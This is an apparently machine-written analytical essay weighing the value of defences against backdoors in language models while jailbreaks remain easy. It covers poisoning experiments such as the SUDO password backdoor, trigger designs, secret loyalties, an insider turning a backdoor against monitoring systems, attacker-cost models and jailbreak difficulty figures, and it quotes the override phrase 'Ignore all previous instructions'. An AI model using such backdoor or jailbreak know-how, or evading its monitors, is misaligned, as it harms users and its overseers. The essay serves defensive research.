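# The value of defending AI models against backdoors while jailbreaks remain easy

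## Backdoors, jailbreaks and the argument that one makes the other irrelevant

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a word, a topic or a date. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model itself. Either attack can get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon or break into a bank's network. Jailbreaks have mostly been easier, so anyone who spends money on stopping backdoors has to explain why an attacker would tamper with a model's training when a cleverly worded prompt will do.

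### How a model is made, and where each attack enters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Commercial developers use far more text, too much for any team of people to check in full.

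A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Some examples teach it to follow instructions, while others teach it to decline harmful requests by pairing them with polite refusals. Many developers then train the model on human judgements of its answers. Finally, the developer tests the model and deploys it for people to use. Some companies publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the parameters private and offer the model through a website or a programming interface. The model may answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent, acting through tools, for example by running commands or editing files.

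Attackers insert backdoors before a model is deployed, usually through data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data to change what the model learns. An attacker might edit web pages that a developer will later collect, or take a job with a contractor that writes fine-tuning examples. An insider, meaning a person or AI system with authorised access to a developer's data, code or models, can insert a backdoor in fewer steps. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also alter them directly and pass the altered model on.

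Jailbreaks enter through the prompt while a model is in use. So does prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, divert it from its user's task. The main difference is the attacker, who is usually the user in a jailbreak but a third party in a prompt injection, where the user is the victim. The terms are not fully settled. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also classifies as backdoors some attacks that work purely through the input after deployment. Those attacks don't change the model, so they fit better with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

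Backdoors vary a good deal in what triggers them. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes about 800 backdoored models built for defenders to practise on. Some react to the token "pls", some to a statement that the year is 2027, some to any mention of Joe Biden, and some to a prompt written in Gen Z slang. In one group, nobody inserts a trigger, and the model produces hostile text whenever the conversation concerns a particular person. The planted behaviours vary too. An unlocking backdoor switches off refusals when triggered, so it does the same job as a jailbreak. A secret loyalty, which is a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, does a very different job. Researchers usually grade all these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces its intended behaviour.

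Conditional behaviour alone does not make a backdoor. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a companion post to the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text reliably changes what a model writes, and nobody considers this a problem.

### Three steps against one

A backdoor attack can usefully be divided into three steps: the attacker has to plant the backdoor, the backdoor has to survive later training and testing, and the trigger has to appear in the model's input once the model is in use. Zhou and colleagues use the standard division into two stages, injection and activation, which leaves out the second step, where many backdoors could fail.

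Planting a backdoor can take surprisingly little data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. But Anthropic, which took part in the study, described these backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse requests. They separately planted a backdoor that turned off refusals by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

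Whether a backdoor survives further training is less certain. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Once it worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How far it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, but they could not find a rule for the relationship. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that later stages of training can overwrite the poisoning of earlier ones, so fine-tuning may also remove a backdoor planted in pretraining.

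A backdoor also has to get past the developer's tests. If it spoils a model's general abilities or leaks into its ordinary behaviour, the developer will notice and won't release the model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only backdoors which would pass a regular audit are worth defending against. Several of their own would have had trouble passing one. In two of the six base models they used, the version with the strongest unlocking backdoor complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, and a developer who saw such figures would probably not release the model.

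The last step is easy if the attacker is also the user, because they can type the trigger themselves. Otherwise, the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input another way, or must have chosen one that will appear without their help, such as a date or a public figure's name.

A jailbreak only requires finding an input that works. A failed attempt takes a few seconds, and the attacker can immediately try again with different wording. Someone who plants a backdoor may wait months to learn whether it worked, and cannot try again on the same model. The best outcome for a jailbreaker is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests of a given kind, so the attacker no longer has to search for new inputs.

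### The SUDO experiment

An early experiment clearly shows the overlap between the two attacks. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a single password that would make a chat model comply with any request. They chose "SUDO", after the command that gives a user administrator's powers on many computers.

They targeted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human judgements. In rough outline, annotators write prompts, compare two answers from the model and mark the more harmless one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model, without annotators grading them.

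The hypothetical attacker is an annotator who writes a harmful request, puts SUDO at the end and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack with a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, adding SUDO and swapping the labels in a random portion of the data. They then trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model.

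Corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than corrupting the chat model. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 comparisons), the smaller reward model preferred the safe answer in only about 43% of test pairs containing the trigger, against 73% for a reward model trained on clean data. Its accuracy without the trigger did not change, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. In the chat model, the trigger began to work only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (some 2,100), regardless of model size. The effect was stronger at 10% (4,253 comparisons). A rate of 3% could be enough if reinforcement learning made two passes over the data, though the backdoor was then weaker. It could also be enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but the trigger then had little effect on other subjects.

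When the attack succeeded, it also worked on harmful prompts and topics that had not appeared in training. One test prompt asked whether to run over a person standing in front of a car who will not move. The 13-billion-parameter model, poisoned at a 5% rate, asked the user to repeat the question. It answered yes when the same prompt ended with SUDO. The word had no effect on a model trained on clean data.

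Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical, and even that figure rests on the generous assumptions that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both phases of training. But the figure may not apply to other ways of planting an unlocking backdoor. Rando and Tramèr could not create a universal password by fine-tuning on example answers alone. Hughes and colleagues later used that simpler method, and their triggers also worked on harmful requests from datasets not used in training. Across six models, the attack success rate of each model's strongest unlocking backdoor ranged from 22% to 82%.

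The backdoor gives the attacker a chat model that answers requests it would otherwise refuse, which is the same result a jailbreak provides. To get it, the attacker has to work as an annotator, submit a couple of thousand false labels and wait for the finished model, and the password is useless on every other company's product. The backdoor does save the attacker from having to search for a prompt that works, but so does a universal jailbreak.

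### The sceptical argument

The case against spending effort on backdoors generalises from examples like this one, and it fits in a few lines:

1. Attackers take the cheapest path to what they want.
2. Jailbreaks are cheap, and cheaper than planting a backdoor, keeping it alive and triggering it.
3. So an attacker will use a jailbreak whether or not the developer blocks backdoors, and blocking them changes nothing.

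The conclusion is about the marginal value of a defence, meaning the expected harm it prevents given every other path that stays open to an attacker. A sceptic can accept that backdoors are feasible and harmful and still put that value near zero, because the attacker can reach the same goal with a jailbreak. The conclusion would no longer hold if jailbreaks became difficult.

The first premise, that attackers take the easiest path, is roughly true, although they don't always know which path is easiest, and some will accept extra difficulty for secrecy. The second premise, that jailbreaks are easy, has a long record of support. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), even bloggers had the resources to develop jailbreaks and keep them working, and the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode the developer's standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models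 for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. This evidence concerns an older generation of chatbots, so the difficulty of jailbreaking a current model has to be established separately.

Part of the sceptic's conclusion also has some support among people who take backdoors very seriously. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, considers three planted attacks: a secret loyalty that is always active, a secret loyalty that waits for a password, and a password that only removes the safety guardrails. It calls the third "a lot less worrying" than the other two, but does not give the ease of jailbreaking as the reason. It adds that such a password could be much more dangerous than other ways of getting an unrestricted model, because an insider might use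 it to take over the AI systems that are supposed to report an attack.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise, because easy jailbreaks make backdoors redundant only if a jailbreak would serve the person who would otherwise plant the backdoor, for the same purpose, from the same position and about as dependably. The SUDO experiment more or less meets these conditions by design, but in other cases each one needs checking.

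In the experiment, the dishonest annotator who plants the backdoor also uses it later by typing the password. But an attacker who poisons a model that other people will use may never get to write a prompt, and honest users won't jailbreak the model for the attacker. If the model reads outside material, the attacker might be able to use prompt injection, and then the relevant comparison is between a backdoor and a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak.

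Someone who plants a backdoor may also have a different goal from someone who uses a jailbreak. Of the four backdoor behaviours in Hughes and colleagues' collection, only the one that unlocks the model clearly duplicates a jailbreak. Another makes the model label harmful messages as safe. The other two make its answers strongly negative, either in general or about one named person (the researchers used Elon Musk). A jailbreak doesn't help an attacker who wants millions of people to read hostile text about a rival, because it produces that text only in the attacker's own session.

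Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, observe that most jailbreaks need only ordinary use of a model, while most backdoor attacks require access to its parameters. They add that fine-tuning datasets tend to be small and carefully selected, which makes them hard to poison. For outsiders, this supports scepticism about the value of backdoor defences, because someone who cannot plant a backdoor will jailbreak the model or give up. Someone who already holds the parameters may have an even easier option than a jailbreak, such as fine-tuning the refusals away, so a backdoor can be redundant for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

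Reliability is the hardest of the four to judge in general. A jailbreak may work on one request and fail on the next, and a developer who notices it can patch it. A trigger that has survived training and testing stays in the model until someone finds it or replaces the model. But planted triggers fail too, as the success rates of 22% to 82% show. The difference in reliability hardly matters to a user who can keep retrying, but it matters much more to an attacker who has one chance, inside an automated process, with nobody to reword the prompt.

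## How to calculate the value of closing one attack path

Jailbreaks and backdoors differ in the resources they require and in how often they work, so one may be a good substitute for the other, a poor one or no substitute at all. To estimate the value of a backdoor defence, the defender uses these differences to predict what each attacker will do with and without it, then adds up the harm the defence prevents.

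### The attacker's choice and the defender's gain

Take one attacker with one goal and several paths to it. Each path has a probability of success, p, and a cost, c, which includes the attacker's time and the risk of punishment as well as money. If the goal is worth V to the attacker, the expected payoff of a path is

payoff = p × V − c

The attacker takes the path with the highest payoff, or does not attack if every payoff is negative.

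A defence lowers p or raises c on one path. The attacker then compares the paths again and may carry on as before, switch or give up. Attackers differ in what they want and in which paths they can reach, so the defender has to repeat the comparison for each type of attacker and add the results:

value of the defence = sum over attacker types of [attempts × harm per success × (success probability before − success probability after)] − cost of the defence

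"Attempts" means the attacks that would happen without the defence. The success probability is for the path the attacker takes, and it is zero if the attacker gives up. If successful attacks on the two paths would cause different amounts of harm, the defender has to multiply each path's success probability by its harm before subtracting.

The value of a defence depends on the harm an attack would do to everyone else, which can differ greatly from the value of the goal to the attacker, which predicts the attacker's behaviour. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) mentions a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Everyone else presumably spent much more than that on filtering and deleting the messages.

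The formula extends a well-known one. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the net benefit of spending z on security as

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where v is the probability that an attack succeeds without the new spending, S(z, v) is the probability with it, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. For two broad families of the function S, they prove that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. They leave open whether this ceiling holds for other functions. They also assume a single threat, whose frequency the firm cannot influence, so nobody in their model ever switches to another path.

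In a footnote to the same article, Gordon and Loeb imagine two independent threats, with an 80% and a 90% chance of occurring. Each causes a breach one time in ten when it occurs, and only the first breach does damage. The chance of a loss is 16.28%, slightly less than the 17% that simple addition would give, because sometimes both threats succeed. Removing the more frequent threat lowers the chance of a loss by 8.28 percentage points instead of 9. Accidental overlap therefore reduces the value of closing that path by only about 8%, while an attacker who deliberately switches to the other path can reduce it to zero.

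### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the goal is worth 100 to the attacker. A backdoor costs 20 and succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected payoff is 60. A defence cuts the success rate to 10%, which lowers the expected payoff to −10. The same attacker could also try a rival path to the same goal, at a cost of 1. The value of the defence depends on how often that rival path works.

| Success rate of the rival path | Attacker's choice without the defence | Attacker's choice with the defence | Change in the attacker's success rate |
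|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rival (payoff 89) | Rival | None |
| 50% | Backdoor (60, against 49 for the rival) | Rival | 80% to 50% |
| 5% | Backdoor (60, against 4 for the rival) | Rival | 80% to 5% |
| No rival path | Backdoor (60) | No attack | 80% to zero |

If the attacker has no other path, the success rate falls to zero rather than 10%, because a backdoor that works one time in ten is no longer worth planting.

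Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, a backdoor works 80% of the time, each success does 1,000 units of harm, and closing the backdoor costs the equivalent of 2,000 units a year. If attackers can switch to another path that works half the time, the defence prevents 3,000 units of harm a year, for a net benefit of 1,000. If they have no other path, the net benefit is 6,000. If the other path works 90% of the time, attackers would already prefer it to the backdoor, so the defence prevents no harm and the defender loses 2,000 units.

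The value of the defence drops abruptly to zero once the rival path succeeds more than 61% of the time, because the rival's payoff then exceeds the backdoor's. At 60%, the defence still lowers the attacker's success rate by 20 points. At 62%, the attacker would already be using the rival path, even though the backdoor would work more often, so the defence achieves nothing. Near that threshold, a small improvement in jailbreak resistance could make a backdoor defence worth having.

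*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who makes choices to Gordon and Loeb's model. Here too, the best level of spending changes abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability varies. The defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model recommends, so allowing for an attacker's reactions does not always weaken the case for a defence.

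The example also charges the backdoor's full cost to a single attack. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) point out that a thief looking for a flaw in widely used software compares the cost of finding it with the loot from every organisation that runs the software. If a backdoor costs 20 and the attacker uses it ten times, the cost per use falls to 2 and the payoff per use rises to 78. A rival attack that still costs 1 per use would then have to succeed more than 79% of the time to be the better choice.

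The number of times an attacker can use a path depends on how soon defenders notice it. For a thief who robs similar targets one after another, Schechter and Smith calculate the total value of a flaw as the expected profit from one theft divided by the probability that a theft exposes the flaw. If that probability is 10%, the thief can expect to use the flaw ten times, and if it is 1%, a hundred times. A path that defenders rarely notice can therefore justify a high initial cost, even when a cheaper path is more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

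### When the paths differ only in cost

Closing a path can also deter some attackers without lowering the success rate of those who remain. Suppose a backdoor and a jailbreak each succeed 90% of the time, but the backdoor costs 50 and the jailbreak 70 (usually the jailbreak is cheaper). The backdoor is worth using for anyone who values the goal above about 56, since 90% of 56 is roughly 50. The jailbreak is worth using only above about 78, so closing the backdoor deters attackers who value the goal between about 56 and 78.

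Blocking the backdoor deters attackers who value the goal at between 56 and 78. Those below 56 would not have attacked anyway, and those above 78 spend an extra 20 and succeed just as often. The benefit therefore depends on how many attackers fall within that band. If the likely attackers are curious amateurs who value the goal at 10 and governments that value it at 10,000, there may be nobody in it.

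The band would widen if jailbreaks became more expensive. If a jailbreak's price were 100, blocking the backdoor would deter everyone who values the goal at between 56 and 111. If the price were 1, every attacker with access to both would already use the jailbreak, so blocking the backdoor would deter none of them. Progress against jailbreaks therefore raises the value of backdoor defences, at least against attackers who could use either.

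Blocking a backdoor can make an attacker more likely to succeed. Suppose the backdoor costs 1 and works half the time, while the rival path costs 50 and works 90% of the time. An attacker who values the goal at 100 prefers the backdoor, with an expected payoff of 49 against 40. If the defender blocks it, the attacker switches to the rival path and succeeds more often. Attackers who value the goal at less than about 56 give up, so the overall effect depends on how much different attackers value the goal.

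### Rival paths, separate attackers and successive steps

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced a diagram that shows which attacks can replace one another. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. A burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. The burglar needs only one of these, so opening the safe costs as much as the cheapest option. Some branches consist of steps that must all succeed, so their costs are added together. For example, to overhear the combination, the burglar has to eavesdrop on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud.

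In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Raising that person's pay might increase the necessary bribe to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. The countermeasure therefore adds $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, even though it adds $60,000 to the cost of bribery.

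Schneier applies the same reasoning to PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether their keys were long enough, although an attacker could much more easily record what they typed. Schneier compares lengthening the key to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good. Sceptics see backdoor defences as another such stake. But Schneier adds that which branches matter depends on the attacker. Bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may be willing to risk prison.

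If two attacks belong to different attackers, neither substitutes for the other, so the defender can value each defence separately. For example, 1,000 people a year might jailbreak a model and do 1 unit of harm each, while a single attacker wants to plant a backdoor that would do 1,000 units. This attacker has an 80% chance of success and no use for a jailbreak. Blocking the backdoor prevents 800 units of expected harm, however easy jailbreaks are. A defender who only counted attacks might miss this, because nearly all of them are jailbreaks.

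An attack that needs several steps to succeed is easier to stop, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of a backdoor's three steps (planting, survival and triggering) succeeds about 93% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 80% of the time, as in the example above. A test that catches seven out of eight otherwise successful backdoors reduces this to 10%, even if the defender improves nothing at the other steps. The defender can choose whichever step is easiest to block, but if the attacker has alternative paths, the defender has to deal with all of them.

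The economics paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2002) uses a related distinction for systems that several people maintain, which it compares to a city's defences. Protecting the city is a "weakest link" problem if it has one wall and its safety depends on the lowest point, and a "best shot" problem if it has several walls and only the highest matters. Rival paths resemble the low points of a single wall, and successive steps resemble walls one behind another, though Varian was writing about people sharing work, not kinds of attack.

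In the weakest-link case, effort on a section that is already higher than its neighbour is wasted, so the best plan raises all the sections together and bears the cost of each. For attackers who can use either path, this suggests that neither backdoor defences nor jailbreak defences should get far ahead of the other. When Varian adds an adversary, the outcome depends on each side's costs relative to what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* places AI developers in the worse position on jailbreaks, because new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences.

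All this assumes that the defender knows which path is weakest, but *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who doesn't. This defender can pay to block each possible attack but knows only roughly what each one costs the attacker. The attacker knows the costs exactly and uses the cheapest unblocked attack, provided it is profitable. After each round, the defender can block more attacks.

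In one of their cases there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows the order should block the 11 cheapest, after which no attacks occur, presumably because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000. Blocking only the five cheapest would prevent very little, because it would leave a profitable attack at $20,000. The first few defences pay off only as part of a larger programme, so valuing each one alone, with everything else left open, can make them all look useless.

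When Böhme and Moore's defender is very uncertain and can invest only once, its best choice is to block nothing, and attacks come in every round. If it can respond to attacks as they happen, it should block seven attack paths at the start, and attacks then come in about 16% of rounds. This is weak support for developers waiting until attackers use backdoors before spending much on backdoor defenses, because the defender in the model notices each attack and loses only $25,000 from an asset worth $1 million. Backdoors are designed to be hard to notice, and one use might do far more damage than that. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, so their 37% ceiling is also a poor guide to the worst cases.

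### How often criminals switch

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, called displacement, for decades. When the police or a shop makes one crime harder, some offenders may move to another place, target or method. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding. They concluded that displacement was the exception and that, when it occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime.

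*The Evidence on Displacement*, a summary of their results by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks them down by type. Evaluators checked for displacement about 570 times and found it in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found the opposite, a fall in crimes the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The nearest equivalent to replacing a backdoor with a jailbreak is a change of method. Evaluators checked for that only 49 times and found it 11 times (22%). For example, after New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery.

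These percentages cannot go straight into the formula. The 22% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of offenders who changed their methods. Some evaluations may have missed displacement, and offenders may also have moved to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. In *Appendix A*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the figures as a general guide, because many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later meta-analysis, used more formal methods, but it examines whether crime moves to nearby areas, which has less to do with a change of method.

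The reasons offenders switch are more useful here than the averages. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is most likely when offenders are highly motivated, know how to commit the alternative crime and have an opportunity close by. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has better security. But someone who can plant a backdoor and only wants a model without refusals will almost certainly switch to a jailbreak if one works. Switching in the other direction is much harder, because someone whose jailbreak stops working may have no way to plant a backdoor.

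Payment-card fraud is a closer comparison than shoplifting, and it supports the sceptics. Böhme and Moore report that after British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases made without the card present also rose much more than the banks had forecast. These criminals wanted money, already had the skills and could reach an unprotected system. The increase elsewhere may still have been smaller than the decrease in shops, so the PINs were not necessarily worthless. But the criminals' response suggests that averages from street crime understate how quickly skilled attackers switch.

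### Attackers who choose badly

The calculation assumes that attackers know the cost and success rate of every path. Schechter and Smith assume only that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, and they do not apply this assumption to terrorists. Herley notes that criminals often cannot tell which attacks will be profitable. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* gives the example of a dog's name, which will occasionally open its owner's bank account, although finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

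Herley uses such cases to argue against the idea that a defence is worthless unless it blocks every attack. If that were true, almost every security measure would have zero marginal benefit, and the many people who ignore security advice would be in constant trouble. But Herley is writing about criminals who want to make money from two billion internet users, and accepts the all-or-nothing view for systems that need very high security. A leading AI developer may face attackers who target it specifically and do not need to make a profit, and a single open path could be enough for them.

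Attackers' mistakes also affect the value of keeping a defence secret. In the example where the rival path works half the time, an attacker who knows about the backdoor defence switches to that path, and the success rate falls from 80% to 50%. If the attacker doesn't know and keeps planting backdoors, the rate falls to 10%. With no rival path, publicity works better than secrecy because an informed attacker gives up. It might even deter more people than the defence could stop. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes part of the unexpected benefit of crime prevention to offenders being unsure how far the increased risk extends.

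Publicity can also correct an attacker's mistake. Suppose the jailbreak works 90% of the time, but the attacker believes it works only 50% of the time and so plants a backdoor. News of the defence pushes this attacker towards the jailbreak, and their success rate rises from 80% to 90%. Mistakes in the other direction are probably more common, because a jailbreak is much quicker to test than a backdoor. An attacker who dislikes uncertainty will lean towards the jailbreak, which again supports the sceptics.

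The assumption that attackers choose only one path may matter more. Suppose they can try the cheaper jailbreak first and plant a backdoor only if it fails. If the jailbreak works 90% of the time, the two attacks together succeed 98% of the time, so closing the backdoor path lowers the success rate by 8 points, where the earlier calculation gave no reduction. If the jailbreak works 50% of the time, closing the path lowers the rate from 90% to 50%. Both figures assume that the two attacks fail independently and that a failed jailbreak does not alert the developer or use up the attacker's only chance. An attacker who has to plant the backdoor in advance must decide whether it is worth having as a backup. With the 50% jailbreak, it adds 40 to the attack's expected value at a cost of 20, so the attacker will plant it. With the 90% jailbreak, it adds only 8, so the attacker will rely on the jailbreak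 alone.

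## How hard jailbreaks are now, and why that matters for backdoors

The sceptical argument depends on jailbreaks being easy, but "easy" can mean several things. Getting one forbidden answer out of a model is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, which anyone with an elaborate plan needs. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK government's testing, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges such a plan requires. Even a universal jailbreak loses much of its value if the developer patches it within a week, or if searching for it gets the attacker's account closed.

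### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, supports the sceptics on the main point. The institute, a government research body, had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

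The effort required had increased a great deal, however. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the second, an expert worked for more than seven hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily.

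Subjects other than biology have had less protection. Davies gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the gap is that developers often add classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and a classifier for biology doesn't screen for fraud. Developers can also block a subject more strictly if few people have innocent reasons to ask about it.

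Robustness varied as widely between developers as between subjects. Some very recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others resisted attacks by specialists for many hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore cannot expect greater capability alone to make its models robust, but it can make them more robust by working on its defences.

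### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in dollars the difference between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same 1,500 jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known components, and one experienced attacker put together the other 500. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

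| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that the cost of breaking Grok fell to $24 for help with cyberattacks alone. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what one would sell for. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, so the real cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way could be much higher, and the toolkit might never produce one.

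The test may also have made the models look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which take more resources but work best against well-defended models. In a hand-labelled sample, their automatic grader also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes.

Other people have jailbroken models that passed FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They add that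 days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak, though a narrow one. So the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test could still be jailbroken, although it had become much harder.

### The newest models

Results from the autumn of 2026 are mixed, though the best models have mostly improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance slip in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and adjusted the models' refusals in response.

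Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%.

These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone with a 2.9% chance each time would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts, and a 90% chance after 79. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker may need more or fewer than this. A model that resists one approach will probably resist similar ones, which raises the number, but a skilled attacker also learns from each failure, which lowers it.

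Skill seems to matter a lot in jailbreaking. In Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or about once in 36 messages. Only about a quarter succeeded at all, even though all had volunteered. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

Some widely used chatbots were still easy to jailbreak in the summer. Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). No model was fully resistant, and the highest success rate was 88%. Jailbreaks therefore remain easy on many models and for most subjects. It is doubtful that they are easy on the best-defended models when the subject is biological weapons or cyberattacks,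 particularly if the attacker is an amateur or needs a universal jailbreak.

### Models whose refusals anyone can remove

None of this progress protects an open-weight model. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any classifier that came with the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests open-weight models without outside classifiers because a motivated attacker would run them that way. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

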